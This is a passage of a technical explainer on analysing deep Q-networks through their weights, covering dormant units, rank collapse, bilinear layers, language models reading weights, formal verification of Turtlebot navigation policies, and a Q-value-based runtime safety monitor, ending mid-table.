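Large weights can also cancel out. Between 0.2 and 0.5 metres, both of the robot's units are active. One rises with distance as fast as the other falls, so Q(forward) stays at 3.

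The order of the units in a hidden layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units along with their weights doesn't change the network's output, and a layer of 512 units has more than 10^1,166 possible orders. Unit 17 in one trained network therefore has no particular relation to unit 17 in a network trained from another random start, and subtracting one network's weights from the other's is meaningless. Copies saved during a single training run can be compared this way, because training doesn't reorder the units.

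### What first-layer filters show

Rescaling a unit multiplies all its incoming weights by the same factor, which preserves their proportions. Developers can therefore compare the weights within one unit if its inputs share a scale. The inputs to the first layer of an Atari network share a scale because each is the brightness of a pixel, and developers can draw each filter as a set of small pictures. The 2015 deep Q-network has 32 first-layer filters, each covering an 8-by-8 patch of four frames. Together they contain 8,192 weights, about half a per cent of the roughly 1.7 million in a network with 18 actions.

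*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) collects agents trained on 55 games with seven algorithms, including deep Q-learning. Some filters in the agents trained with gradients resembled edge detectors, though they were less crisp than those in networks trained on photographs. In Venture, a game that deep Q-learning often failed to learn, the filters looked more like random noise.

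Most filters repeated a similar pattern across the four frames, with weaker weights on the three older ones. Felipe Such and colleagues suggest this is because rewards depend more on what is on the screen now. Agents trained by evolution, which changes weights at random and keeps the changes that score well, did not favor the newest frame.

For deep Q-learning, the team divided the average size of the weights on the older frames by the average size on the newest, and ranked the games by this ratio. An earlier study had used information theory to identify eight games in which the agent's actions depended on past frames. Six of these were among the top 12 in the new ranking, compared with about two expected by chance. This is good evidence that the ratio is informative, even though filters with large weights count for more in the averages. But an agent with a low ratio may still use the older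 frames, because small weights on them may be enough to detect that a ball is moving.

Beyond the first layer, a weight connects one unit's output to another unit, so a picture of it means little by itself. To find out what deeper units did, Such and colleagues watched their activations during play. They found a unit in the third layer of one Seaquest agent that responded to submarines, then searched recorded frames for the image patches that activated it most and confirmed that these showed submarines. They also generated artificial images to push a deep Q-network's outputs as high or low as possible, but could not interpret the images.

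*Deep Q-Learning and Explainable AI* (Dammann, 2021), a student report from HAW Hamburg, followed filters through three million steps of training. In one Breakout filter, the strongest weights moved from the top right to the bottom left over the four frames, which suggests that it detects objects moving in that direction. After about 1.5 million steps, it responded only to such objects. Another filter responded to horizontal lines after half a million steps.

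The general shapes of the filters settled early, but the average change in the weights hardly slowed during training. Dammann concludes that the network was refining its filters and could still change them. The steady rate is weak evidence for this, because his optimiser, Adam, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so weights can keep moving at much the same speed even when the gradients are mostly noise.

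In Beamrider, a shooting game, the agents' returns fell by around 30% in the second half of training while the first-layer filters stayed the same. Dammann suspects that this forgetting happened in deeper layers. One could check by putting the deeper layers from the best saved copy back into the final network and seeing whether the returns recover.

He also tested whether filters learned in one game were useful in another. He copied the convolutional layers of a Breakout agent, froze them, and trained only the remaining layers on new games. The Ms. Pacman agent did notably worse than normal, and the Beamrider agent seemed to learn nothing. Dammann had expected Beamrider to be the easier case because it looks more like Breakout. When he examined the copied filters on a Beamrider screen, he found none that responded to the enemies. The report covers only a few agents, but this experiment goes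 further than looking at pictures because it tested whether the rest of the network could use the filters.

### Dormant units

Some statistics about a network's units can help explain why an agent has stopped improving. Computing them requires a sample of states as well as the weights, because they measure how active each unit is.

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare each unit's average activation with the average for its layer. If h_i(x) is the activation of unit i for input x and the layer has H units, the unit's score is

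$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_x\,|h_k(x)|}$$

A unit with average activity scores 1. A unit is τ-dormant if its score is no higher than a threshold τ. With τ = 0, a dormant unit outputs zero for every state in the sample.

A ReLU that always outputs zero is unlikely to recover, because the gradient for its incoming weights is also zero and training doesn't adjust them. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a unit with a smooth activation function and a score of zero also has a zero gradient for every input in the sample.

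Sokar and colleagues found that the share of dormant units in deep Q-networks rose steadily during training on Atari games. The targets in deep Q-learning keep changing, so they tested whether this could be the cause by training an image classifier with fixed labels and with labels they repeatedly shuffled. The number of dormant units fell with fixed labels but rose with shuffled ones, increasing sharply at each shuffle.

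They then trained Q-networks on a fixed set of recorded games, so that the agent's behaviour could no longer change the data. The number of dormant units still increased with the usual moving targets, but decreased with fixed random targets. The moving targets therefore seem to be the main cause of dormancy, and changes in the data a minor one.

Dormant units tended to stay dormant, and removing them during training didn't hurt performance. Removing a unit that outputs zero has no immediate effect, but the result shows that the agent didn't need those units later either.

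The standard agent makes one update every four steps of play. When agents instead made one or two updates per step, they had more dormant units and performed worse. Doubling or quadrupling the width of the layers left the percentage of dormant units about the same.

To test whether a network with many dormant units could still learn, Sokar and colleagues trained one to copy a good agent. Its performance got worse, while a new network with random weights kept improving on the same task. This shows that earlier training had damaged the network's ability to learn, but not that dormant units were the cause, because a trained network differs from a new one in many other ways.

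The best evidence that dormant units matter comes from ReDo, a method that, at regular intervals, gives each dormant unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. On 17 Atari games with five runs each, ReDo prevented the performance collapse caused by frequent updates. Resetting random units or the most active ones instead made performance collapse, so the benefit depended on which units were reset.

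*Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) keeps the formula but replaces each activation with the size of the loss gradient at that unit, because a unit can be active and still receive almost no learning signal. In a test with a simulated walking dog, agents with a larger share of low-gradient units performed worse.

### Loss of rank

A layer can lose capacity even if all its units are active. If all 512 units in a layer always output the same number as each other, each has a dormancy score of 1, but the layer provides only one distinct number for each input.

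Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with the effective rank of the last hidden layer. They put the activations for a batch of states into a table Φ, with one row per state and one column per unit. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, breaks the table down into independent patterns and gives the strength σ of each. The effective rank is the number of patterns needed to account for 99% of the total strength:

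$$\mathrm{srank}(\Phi) = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i} \ge 0.99\right\}$$

Here d is the number of units, and the patterns are ordered from strongest to weakest. If their strengths are 90, 9.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first two account for 99.5% of the total, so the effective rank is 2.

In deep Q-networks trained on recorded Atari games, the effective rank rose at first and then fell, often to between 20 and 100 out of a possible 512. Performance usually fell with it. Using four times as much data didn't prevent the drop, and more updates per step of play made it happen sooner.

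Kumar and colleagues traced the collapse in rank to bootstrapping, the use of the network's own estimates in its targets. The rank collapsed even when they gave the network new random weights before each round of fitting, so damage building up in one set of weights was not the only cause. It also collapsed when the network estimated the values of a fixed policy. The rank stayed high when they trained the network on actual returns instead of its own estimates.

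They also proved, for a simplified model of training, that repeated bootstrapping widens the difference between strong and weak patterns. Suppose each round keeps a fraction s of a pattern's strength from the previous round and adds 1 from the rewards. After many rounds, its strength approaches 1 + s + s² + …, or 1/(1 − s). Two patterns that start at 1 approach 20 and 2 if their fractions are 0.95 and 0.5.

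The researchers tested whether a weighted sum of the hidden activations could reproduce the correct Q-values in a small grid world where they could calculate those values. The error grew as the rank fell, and by the end of training the network could not represent the correct values at all.

### What these statistics leave out

Both statistics depend on the scale of the units, which has no effect on the Q-values. The robot's network shows how badly this can mislead a developer. If distances are spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre, multiplying the first unit's output by 100 and dividing its output weight by 100 changes the measurements as follows:

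| Measure | Original network | Rescaled network |
|---|---|---|
| Activation score of h₁ | 1.44 | 1.99 |
| Activation score of h₂ | 0.56 | 0.008 |
| Gradient score of h₁ | 1 | 0.02 |
| Gradient score of h₂ | 1 | 1.98 |
| Effective rank | 2 | 1 |

The activation score now marks the second unit as nearly dormant, while the gradient score marks the first, although both units affect the Q-values exactly as much as before. Sokar and colleagues normally used a threshold of 0.1, at which ReDo would reset the second unit and reduce Q(forward) at the obstacle from 5 to 0. Rescaling by a factor of 100 is extreme, but a developer should still set a supposedly dormant unit's output to zero and recompute the Q-values before concluding that the network doesn't use it. Rescaling can't change a score of exactly zero.

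A low rank can be harmless. Kumar and colleagues note that rank also falls in ordinary supervised learning, where this usually helps a network generalise. In a game with four actions, a last hidden layer of rank 4 would be enough for perfect play, because its patterns could be the four correct Q-values. Such a network might have trouble learning a new task, but its current estimates would be correct.

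Dormancy scores and effective rank contain no information about what the agent has learned to do. Suppose a developer swaps the output weights for "left" and "right" in a trained corridor agent. The hidden activations for any given batch of states stay the same, so both statistics do too, but the agent now walks into the pit instead of to the goal.

### Layers that multiply instead of switching

ReLUs make weights hard to analyse because each unit switches on or off depending on the input. A bilinear layer has no switches. Each unit computes two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them together. With weights w and v, its output is

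$$(w\cdot x)(v\cdot x) = x^{\mathsf T}(w v^{\mathsf T})\,x$$

If the network then adds up the units with output weights u_a, the total can be written with a single table of numbers M:

$$x^{\mathsf T} M x, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a u_a\left(w_a v_a^{\mathsf T} + v_a w_a^{\mathsf T}\right)$$

The entries of M show how each pair of inputs jointly affects the output. Eigendecomposition, a standard operation in linear algebra, splits M into separate input patterns e_i with strengths λ_i:

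$$x^{\mathsf T} M x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(e_i\cdot x)^2$$

Each pattern contributes independently of the others. For example, suppose a unit multiplies the closeness of an obstacle c by the robot's speed v. Its output can be rewritten as

$$cv = \tfrac{1}{4}(c+v)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(c-v)^2$$

With c = 2 and v = 3, this gives 6.25 − 0.25 = 6. The first pattern raises the output when both inputs are high, and the second lowers it when they differ.

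This approach solves both problems from the start of the section, because multiplying a unit's output by 100 and dividing its output weight by 100 leaves M unchanged, and reordering the units only changes the order of the terms in the sum. But the scale of the inputs still matters, and squaring removes the sign, so a pattern and its exact opposite have the same effect.

In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) used this method on small image classifiers. For handwritten digits, the strongest patterns looked like pen strokes or whole digits, and keeping only a handful per digit reduced accuracy by only 0.01%. The strongest patterns were also similar across training runs. In networks trained without safeguards against overfitting, the patterns were concentrated on stray pixels, so the overfitting was visible from the weights alone.

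Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, tried the method on an agent that guides a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. They replaced the ReLUs in its convolutional network with bilinear layers and trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), so the network outputs probabilities for the actions rather than Q-values. The bilinear agents performed about as well as ordinary ones in four games.

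To find out how the network detected cheese, Oozeer and colleagues collected 2,000 mazes with cheese at one particular position and 2,000 without, then trained a simple classifier on the network's activations to tell them apart. They used this classifier to choose which combination of outputs to decompose. Two of the resulting patterns together acted as a cheese detector. One responded most strongly at the cheese but also responded to other things, and the other reduced those extra responses.

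Another method is to remove patterns and see which ones the agent needs. In a test on 20 mazes, the agent kept its full performance with only two patterns per output channel in every convolutional layer. The network's computation can therefore be made much smaller, but the test doesn't show what each remaining pattern does.

Oozeer and colleagues report "significant challenges" in interpreting the patterns without data. Even the inputs that activated a pattern most strongly usually didn't explain it. Pearce and colleagues had an easier task, because they could project their patterns straight back onto an image's pixels through a single bilinear layer. In a deeper network, a pattern combines the outputs of earlier layers, which also need interpreting.

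A developer with an ordinary deep Q-network would first have to train a new agent with bilinear layers. As with agents converted to predict the timing of rewards, an explanation of the new agent may not apply to the old one's mistakes.

### Language models as readers of weights

In November 2026, two studies tested whether a general-purpose language model can work out what a small network does by reading its weights as text. Both used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and neither included a Q-network.

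Kundu trained four PPO agents on Atari games, using the console's 128 bytes of memory as input instead of the screen. Each network had 13,586 weights. Claude named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts without running the network or seeing a list of possible games. It identified Pong and Freeway every time and Breakout four times out of five, but never Ms. Pacman. It also described two untrained networks as untrained.

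For Pong and Breakout, Claude's answers relied largely on finding the bytes with the largest first-layer weights, then matching them to published lists of what each byte stores, such as the ball's position. Kundu considers only the first step to be reading weights, and the second to be recall. He confirmed that Claude had found the bytes with the largest weights, but that doesn't show that those bytes affect the agent's play most.

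In a second test, he added unused inputs and outputs to networks for four simple control tasks so that all had the same shape. This happened to be the usual shape for Lunar Lander, and Claude answered "Lunar Lander" in 26 of 28 attempts. With a different shape, it named the right task in only 6 of 20 main attempts, and most answers again named a task that normally uses that shape. Counting the repeats with reordered units, Claude was right in all seven answers that mentioned the unused inputs and wrong in the other 21.

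Claude could also repair some agents by editing their weights. One edit raised a car's success rate in the valley task from 0% to 100% over 1,024 episodes, and another raised a hovering Lunar Lander's from 0% to 85.6%. But every edited network implemented a textbook controller, which a language model can write in from prior knowledge without identifying what was wrong with the original weights.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) used image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. Claude was good at calculations involving a few weights. For example, it correctly inferred that one network had stopped training after about three updates. It also noticed that the output weights of a ten-class network divided the classes into two groups, vehicles and animals.

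Ahmed then changed the order of the outputs without changing what the network computed. Claude still found the two groups in their new positions, but named the classes as if they were in their usual order, and all nine pairs it interpreted were wrong. In another case, Claude described a satellite image classifier that was 99.57% accurate as a classifier of animal photographs. It found a feature that responds to dark green and linked it to the correct output, but called the class "frog" instead of "trees".

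Most of Ahmed's tests were single runs, and Claude couldn't use a calculator or run code. A standard Atari Q-network is also much larger than any of these networks. Its 1.7 million weights would take up about 4.4 million tokens (small chunks of text) in Kundu's most compact format, which uses 2.6 tokens per weight.

Ahmed's reordering test would suit a small Q-network. A developer could shuffle the inputs and actions, remove their names, and ask the language model which inputs raise which Q-values. The developer could then check the answer by changing those inputs and recomputing the Q-values.

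## Proving facts about a robot's Q-network from its weights

Testing can easily miss a network's faults. If a network with nine inputs fails only when each input lies in one particular tenth of its range, the fault affects one billionth of all possible inputs, and a million random tests would almost certainly miss it. Formal verification tools use the weights to check a whole region of inputs at once. Researchers have used them to find faults in 780 networks trained to steer a small robot, including 260 Q-networks.

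### From a safety requirement to a claim about Q-values

A requirement such as "don't drive into obstacles" is about the world, while a verification tool works only with the network's inputs and outputs. The developer therefore has to translate the requirement. This means choosing a region X of inputs, such as all sensor readings with an obstacle close ahead, and an action u that would be unsafe there. A greedy agent never takes the unsafe action in that region if

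$$Q(x,u) < \max_{a\neq u} Q(x,a) \quad\text{for every } x \in X$$

A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints, then searches the region for an input that gives the unsafe action the highest Q-value. If it finds one, it returns that input as a counterexample. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the claim. The claim covers only the ranking of the actions, not the accuracy of the Q-values.

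The two-unit robot network from the previous section has Q(forward) = 10 ReLU(x − 0.2) + 10 ReLU(0.5 − x) and Q(turn) = 6. If the robot must turn whenever an obstacle is within half a metre, the claim to prove is that Q(forward) < 6 for every distance x from 0 to 0.5.

### Bounding the Q-values

The simplest method works out the range of each unit's output and adds up the highest values. These are called interval bounds:

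| Distance x | First ReLU | Second ReLU | Upper bound on Q(forward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.5 | 3 + 5 = 8 |
| 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.05 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 + 5 = 5.5 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.05 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.25 | 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 |

The bound of 8 for the whole region is above 6, so it neither proves the claim nor shows that the robot would drive forward. The first unit reaches 0.3 only at x = 0.5 and the second reaches 0.5 only at x = 0, so no single distance produces 8. Splitting the region at 0.25 lowers the bound to 5.5 in both halves, which proves the claim. The true maximum is 5, at x = 0, and splitting the region into quarters gives exactly that bound.

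Splitting takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs. Halving the range of each of nine inputs once produces 512 regions, and halving them all again produces 262,144.

A better method keeps track of how each unit depends on x. Between 0 and 0.5, the first ReLU never rises above the straight line 0.6x, which joins its values at the two ends. The second ReLU is always exactly 0.5 − x. Together they give

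$$Q(\text{forward}) \le 10(0.6x) + 10(0.5 - x) = 5 - 4x \le 5$$

This proves the claim without any splitting. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) treats such methods as ways to evaluate a network on an infinite set of inputs. The result contains every output the network can produce for those inputs, and usually some outputs it can't produce.

### Turning ReLUs into constraints

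An exact solver uses the fact that each ReLU is either on or off. Once the solver fixes which units are on, the Q-values are linear functions of the inputs and easy to maximise. The robot's network has four combinations:

| First unit | Second unit | Distances in the region | Q(forward) | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | on | 0 to 0.2 | 5 − 10x | 5 |
| on | on | 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| on | off | only 0.5 | 10x − 2 | 3 |
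| off | off | none | – | – |

No combination reaches 6, so the claim holds. To give these cases to a standard solver, a developer can add a variable δ to each ReLU that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. If the unit's sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output h must satisfy

$$h \ge 0,\quad h \ge z,\quad h \le u\,\delta,\quad h \le z - l(1-\delta),\quad \delta\in\{0,1\}$$

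Setting δ = 1 forces h to equal z, and setting δ = 0 forces h to be zero. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) uses this kind of encoding to certify a Q-network that estimates safety.

If Q(turn) fell to 4, as in the previous section, the solver could return x = 0 as a counterexample. A developer could find this weakness by reading the original network's weights, but not from the proof about that network.

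A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off units, or about 4 billion for 32 units. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is fast for every network. Solvers save time by using bounds to rule out combinations. In the example, the second unit's sum is never negative in the region, so the solver can skip the cases where that unit is off.

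### Checking 780 robot policies for collisions

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) checked policies for the Turtlebot 3, a research robot with a base of about 14 by 18 cm. The robot has to reach a target without a map. Its network receives seven distances, measured by laser beams 30° apart, plus the direction and distance of the target. It has two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs and three outputs, for driving 5 cm forward, turning 30° left and turning 30° right, with only 483 weights in all. An earlier design had 64 units per layer, but the team found that 16 gave similar accuracy and made verification faster.

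The team trained 260 networks with each of three algorithms: Double DQN, Reinforce and PPO. Only the Double DQN networks output Q-values. Reinforce and PPO normally choose actions at random according to learned probabilities, but for this study the robot always took the action with the highest output. The team kept only networks with a success rate of at least 96% in training, so success rates were little help in choosing among them.

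For an obstacle straight ahead, the region included all inputs where the central beam measured 13.5 to 18.5 cm and the other beams measured at least 20 cm. The target could be in any direction, as long as the robot hadn't almost reached it. The robot has room to turn in all these situations, and if it drives forward, it collides within two steps. Two similar claims covered obstacles 30° to the left and right. The solver, Marabou, usually took seconds per claim and found these violations:

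| Networks with a violation, out of 260 | Double DQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Obstacle to the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Obstacle to the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| At least one of the three | 260 | 256 | 236 |

Every Q-network therefore had at least one input that would make the robot drive into an avoidable obstacle. A robot can still have a 96% success rate, because a single bad input counts as a violation even if the robot almost never encounters it, so the counts don't measure how often any of these robots would crash. Amir and colleagues also ran policies on the physical robot and confirmed that the ones they had identified as flawed behaved badly.

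The guarantee for networks without a violation is weaker than it appears in the table. The solver counted a collision only if the output for driving forward exceeded both others by more than a set margin. Because the three algorithms produce outputs on different scales, Amir and colleagues measured the gap between the highest and second-highest outputs during play and set each algorithm's margin at the 75th percentile. For Double DQN, the margin was 0.042. Three quarters of the sampled decisions had gaps below the margin, but the robot drives forward whenever that output is highest, however small the gap. A network that passed may therefore still drive into an obstacle when the gap is small. In the two-unit network with Q(turn) = 4, the solver would find no violation with a margin of 1.

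The team also tried a search that needs less computation and follows the gradient towards a violation. It found 405 of the 765 violations in the Double DQN networks and 1,421 of the 2,126 overall. This comparison probably exaggerates the solver's advantage. The search started only from the centre of the region and took 40 steps of 0.01, so it could change each input by at most 0.4, which isn't enough to reach the most extreme target directions. More starting points and longer searches would probably have found more violations, but even many failed searches can't prove that there are none.

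### From one decision to a loop

A robot can also fail over a sequence of decisions, for example by turning on the spot forever. Claims about sequences are harder to check because the solver needs a copy of the network for each decision and constraints that link each input to the previous action. Without a map, a developer usually can't calculate what the beams will measure after the robot moves.

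Amir and colleagues avoided this problem by making the angle between the beams equal to the angle of a turn. When the robot turns right, each measurement shifts one beam to the left, and only the rightmost measurement is new. This works only while the robot stays in place, so they checked for loops made up entirely of turns.

In an alternating loop, the robot turns right and then left, which returns it to its starting position. Its policy has no randomness, so it will repeat the same two turns forever. In a full circle, the robot makes 12 turns in the same direction. The table shows violations out of the queries for which Marabou returned an answer:

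| | Double DQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating loop | 260 of 260 | 145 of 260 | 214 of 259 |
| Full circle to the left | 56 of 133 | 5 of 190 | 26 of 224 |
| Full circle to the right | 56 of 117 | 120 of 217 | 30 of 228 |

The two-decision queries involved 64 ReLUs and usually took minutes, while the 12-decision queries involved 384 ReLUs and usually took hours, with many reaching the 12-hour limit. For Double DQN, 44.8% of the answered circle queries found a violation, but 270 of the 520 queries had no answer. The true share across all 520 could be between 22% and 73%, so this is weak evidence about how prone Q-networks are to circling.

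The team also compared five copies saved at different points in each training run. With Double DQN, they found 21 cases in which one copy avoided circling but a later one didn't, compared with 10 for Reinforce and one for PPO. A developer therefore has to verify the exact copy that will control the robot, since a proof about an earlier copy may not hold for it.

### Choosing a policy

Of the 780 networks, 778 violated at least one of the six claims. The remaining two, both trained with PPO, differed in how cautious they were. A policy can avoid collisions by staying far from everything, but it may then take long detours or fail to reach a target near a wall.

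To measure caution, Amir and colleagues used Marabou to check whether a network could ever choose to drive forward with an obstacle at a given distance ahead. They found the shortest such distance to within 1 cm by binary search. One of the two networks could drive forward with an obstacle just over 42 cm away, while the other never did so with an obstacle closer than 88 cm. This favours the first network, because it can take shorter routes. But the solver only had to find one situation in which the robot drives forward at that distance, so the robot may be more cautious in others.

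Amir and colleagues used the counterexamples to reject networks. A developer repairing a network instead would also want to know how much of the region is affected. In the two-unit network with Q(turn) = 4, the robot drives forward in a fifth of the region. Marzari and colleagues compare tools that map such areas. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, an exact tool took 6,352 seconds to find all the unsafe inputs, while an approximate one found 90.8% of them in 12.8 seconds without including any safe ones. Marzari and colleagues suggest using these maps to decide where to collect more training data.

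### Safety over any number of steps

Adding copies of the network can extend a proof from 12 decisions to 13, but never to a run of unlimited length. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) avoids this limit by grouping states. The developer supplies statements about the state, called predicates, such as "the obstacle is more than 0.5 metres away". Two states belong to the same group if the same predicates are true in both. A solver then checks whether the agent's chosen action can lead from any state in one group to any state in another. If no chain of these steps connects a group containing a starting state to a group containing an unsafe state, the policy is safe for runs of any length.

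Suppose the two-unit robot starts more than 0.5 metres from the obstacle and must stay more than 0.5 metres away. Turning leaves the distance unchanged, and driving forward reduces it by at most 0.2 metres. The predicate "x > 0.5" divides the states into a safe group and an unsafe group. The robot could cross into the unsafe group in one step only by driving forward from 0.7 metres or less. But it drives forward only above 0.8 metres, because Q(forward) is no higher than 6 at shorter distances, so it can never reach the unsafe group. The proof needs only one copy of the network to cover any number of steps.

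Whether the method can prove safety depends on the choice of predicates. If "x > 0.9" is the only predicate, all distances of 0.9 metres or less fall into one group, which the robot can enter by moving from 0.95 to 0.75 metres. That group also contains distances below 0.5 metres, so the method can't prove safety, even though the robot never reaches those distances. Adding the predicate "x > 0.5" puts them in a separate group, which lets the method prove safety.

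Having too few predicates makes the groups large, which slows each solver query, but adding too many creates an unmanageable number of groups. Vinzent and his co-authors also save time by first letting whole-number variables take fractional values, which allows them to use Marabou. If this looser problem has no solution, neither does the exact one.

In the 2022 method, developers had to choose the predicates themselves. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) automated this step. The algorithm takes an apparently unsafe path and checks whether the network would choose the actions along it. Suppose the path requires the robot to drive forward at 0.6 metres, but the network would turn there. The algorithm looks for another state in the same group where the network does drive forward, such as 0.9 metres, and adds a predicate that separates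 the two. It then starts again with the smaller groups.

In the experiments, this was the only approach that proved any policies safe, although nuXmv, a general-purpose verification tool, was sometimes better at finding unsafe paths. One of the test tasks was Racetrack, where developers had previously inspected the policies by eye. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out that the 2022 method needs a formal model of the task, which few developers have for a real building or street.

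### How large the networks can be

The best recent evidence on size comes from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems, or 94%. It combines straight-line bounds like the one above with splitting.

The competition's aircraft collision-avoidance networks are similar in form to Q-networks, with one output per possible turn. Each has five inputs, 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 weights. The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million weights, compared with 1.7 million in an Atari Q-network, but its problems covered changes to individual pictures, in some cases to a single pixel. A safety claim about an Atari game would have to cover many different screens, and an Atari network has more than 20,000 ReLUs. One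 group of control problems required claims about the entire range of states, but its networks had only 1,000 to 4,000 weights and two to six inputs.

Verified Q-networks are also small. *ShardNet* (2026) trained and verified one with a single hidden layer of 64 ReLUs for the double integrator, a textbook control problem whose state is a position and a speed. That Q-network identifies safe states and actions instead of predicting ordinary rewards. Its verified safe area was three times as large as that of an earlier method with the same network structure.

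A proof also relies on the tool that produced it being correct. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winner did so once, and the fourth-placed tool did so 94 times. A developer can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but Ladner and colleagues don't yet require tools to supply proofs that another program could check. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers when they run a network. If a claim holds by only a tiny amount, rounding could change the greedy action.

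### What a proof leaves out

The collision claims are about the distances the beams measure, which may differ from the real ones. If a laser passes through a glass door and measures the wall behind it, the input falls outside the region and the proof doesn't apply. The beams can also miss objects between them. At a distance of 18.5 cm, beams 30° apart are nearly 10 cm from each other, so a chair leg could fit between them without affecting any input.

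A developer can allow for small errors by enlarging the region. If a sensor can overestimate distances by up to 3 cm, the claim should cover measurements up to 21.5 cm instead of 18.5 cm. But this doesn't help if the beam misses the obstacle completely.

Proofs about sequences also depend on a model of how the robot and its surroundings behave. The proof for the two-unit robot assumes it moves at most 0.2 metres per step. If it slides 0.35 metres on a wet floor, it can go from 0.81 to 0.46 metres and enter the unsafe group, even though the proof is correct. The Turtlebot queries assume each turn is exactly 30° and nothing else moves. Marzari and colleagues list differences between the modelled and real environment as an open problem for the field.

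A proof covers only the requirements somebody wrote down. A robot that always turns would satisfy all three collision claims, which is one reason to check for loops as well. But the loop claims cover only turning on the spot, so a robot that drives around a table forever would violate none of the six claims. To rule this out, a developer would have to think of it and then describe the table to the solver.

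## Using Q-values to warn of unsafe episodes

A developer who can't prove that an agent is safe can still watch it for signs of trouble while it runs. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif et al., 2023) presents a monitor that needs only the agent's Q-values. At every step, it estimates the probability that the current episode will end in a safety violation, such as a collision. If the estimate is high enough, the monitor raises an alarm, and a human driver or an automatic brake could then take over.

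### Grouping states by their Q-values

An agent rarely meets exactly the same state twice, so a monitor can't simply store the states that came before past crashes. Zolfagharian and colleagues treat two states as the same if their Q-values are similar for every action. They divide each Q-value by a number d and round up:

$$\phi_d(s) = \left(\left\lceil \frac{Q(s,a_1)}{d}\right\rceil,\dots,\left\lceil \frac{Q(s,a_n)}{d}\right\rceil\right)$$

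Suppose d = 0.2 and a state has Q-values of 1.31 and 1.05. Dividing by d gives 6.55 and 5.25, which round up to (7, 6). A state with Q-values of 1.39 and 1.15 gives 6.95 and 5.75, so it also belongs to group (7, 6). But a state with 1.41 and 1.15 falls into group (8, 6), although its Q-values are almost the same as those of the state with 1.39 and 1.15.

The grouping can also hide a small action gap. The pairs (1.25, 1.35) and (1.35, 1.25) both become (7, 7), even though the agent takes a different action in each state.

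The right d depends on the units of reward. If d is too large, groups mix safe and dangerous states. If it is too small, most groups occur in too few episodes for the monitor to learn anything about them. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, d = 0.11 reduced 424,962 recorded states to 1,659 groups.

### From groups to an alarm

To train the monitor, the researchers ran a finished agent from random starting states and labelled each episode as safe or unsafe. They then turned each episode into a list with one entry per group, set to 1 if the agent visited that group and 0 if it didn't. The list doesn't record the order or frequency of the visits.

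A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, learned to predict the labels from these lists. Each tree is a series of yes/no questions, such as whether the agent has visited a certain group. Each tree learns from a different random sample of episodes, and the forest averages their probabilities. As the agent moves through a new episode, the list fills up and the forest updates its estimate at every step.

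The monitor also computes a 95% confidence interval from the spread of the trees' estimates. If m trees have an average of p̄ and a standard deviation of σ, the interval is

$$\bar p \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}$$

The alarm can go off when the upper end of the interval, the average, or the lower end reaches 0.5. With 100 trees, an average of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the interval runs from 0.39 to 0.51, so only the upper-end rule triggers an alarm.

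Zolfagharian and colleagues overstate what this interval shows when they take it to mean that the actual probability of a violation has a 97.5% chance of lying below the upper end. With 400 trees and the same average and spread, the interval would shrink to 0.42–0.48 and the alarm would stay off, although the agent would be in just as much danger. The trees are also trained on the same episodes and can share errors. In practice, using the upper end amounts to setting a somewhat lower alarm threshold.

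### How many violations the monitor predicted

The researchers tested the monitor on 1,000 new episodes in each of three tasks, using agents trained with Double DQN and dueling networks. In Cart-Pole, a violation means the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. In Mountain-Car, a weak car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, and a violation means crossing the left border. In Highway Driving, it means hitting another vehicle.

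| | Cart-Pole | Mountain-Car | Highway Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations predicted | 99 of 99 | 132 of 132 | 40 of 59 |
| False alarms, upper end | 11 | 2 | 46 |
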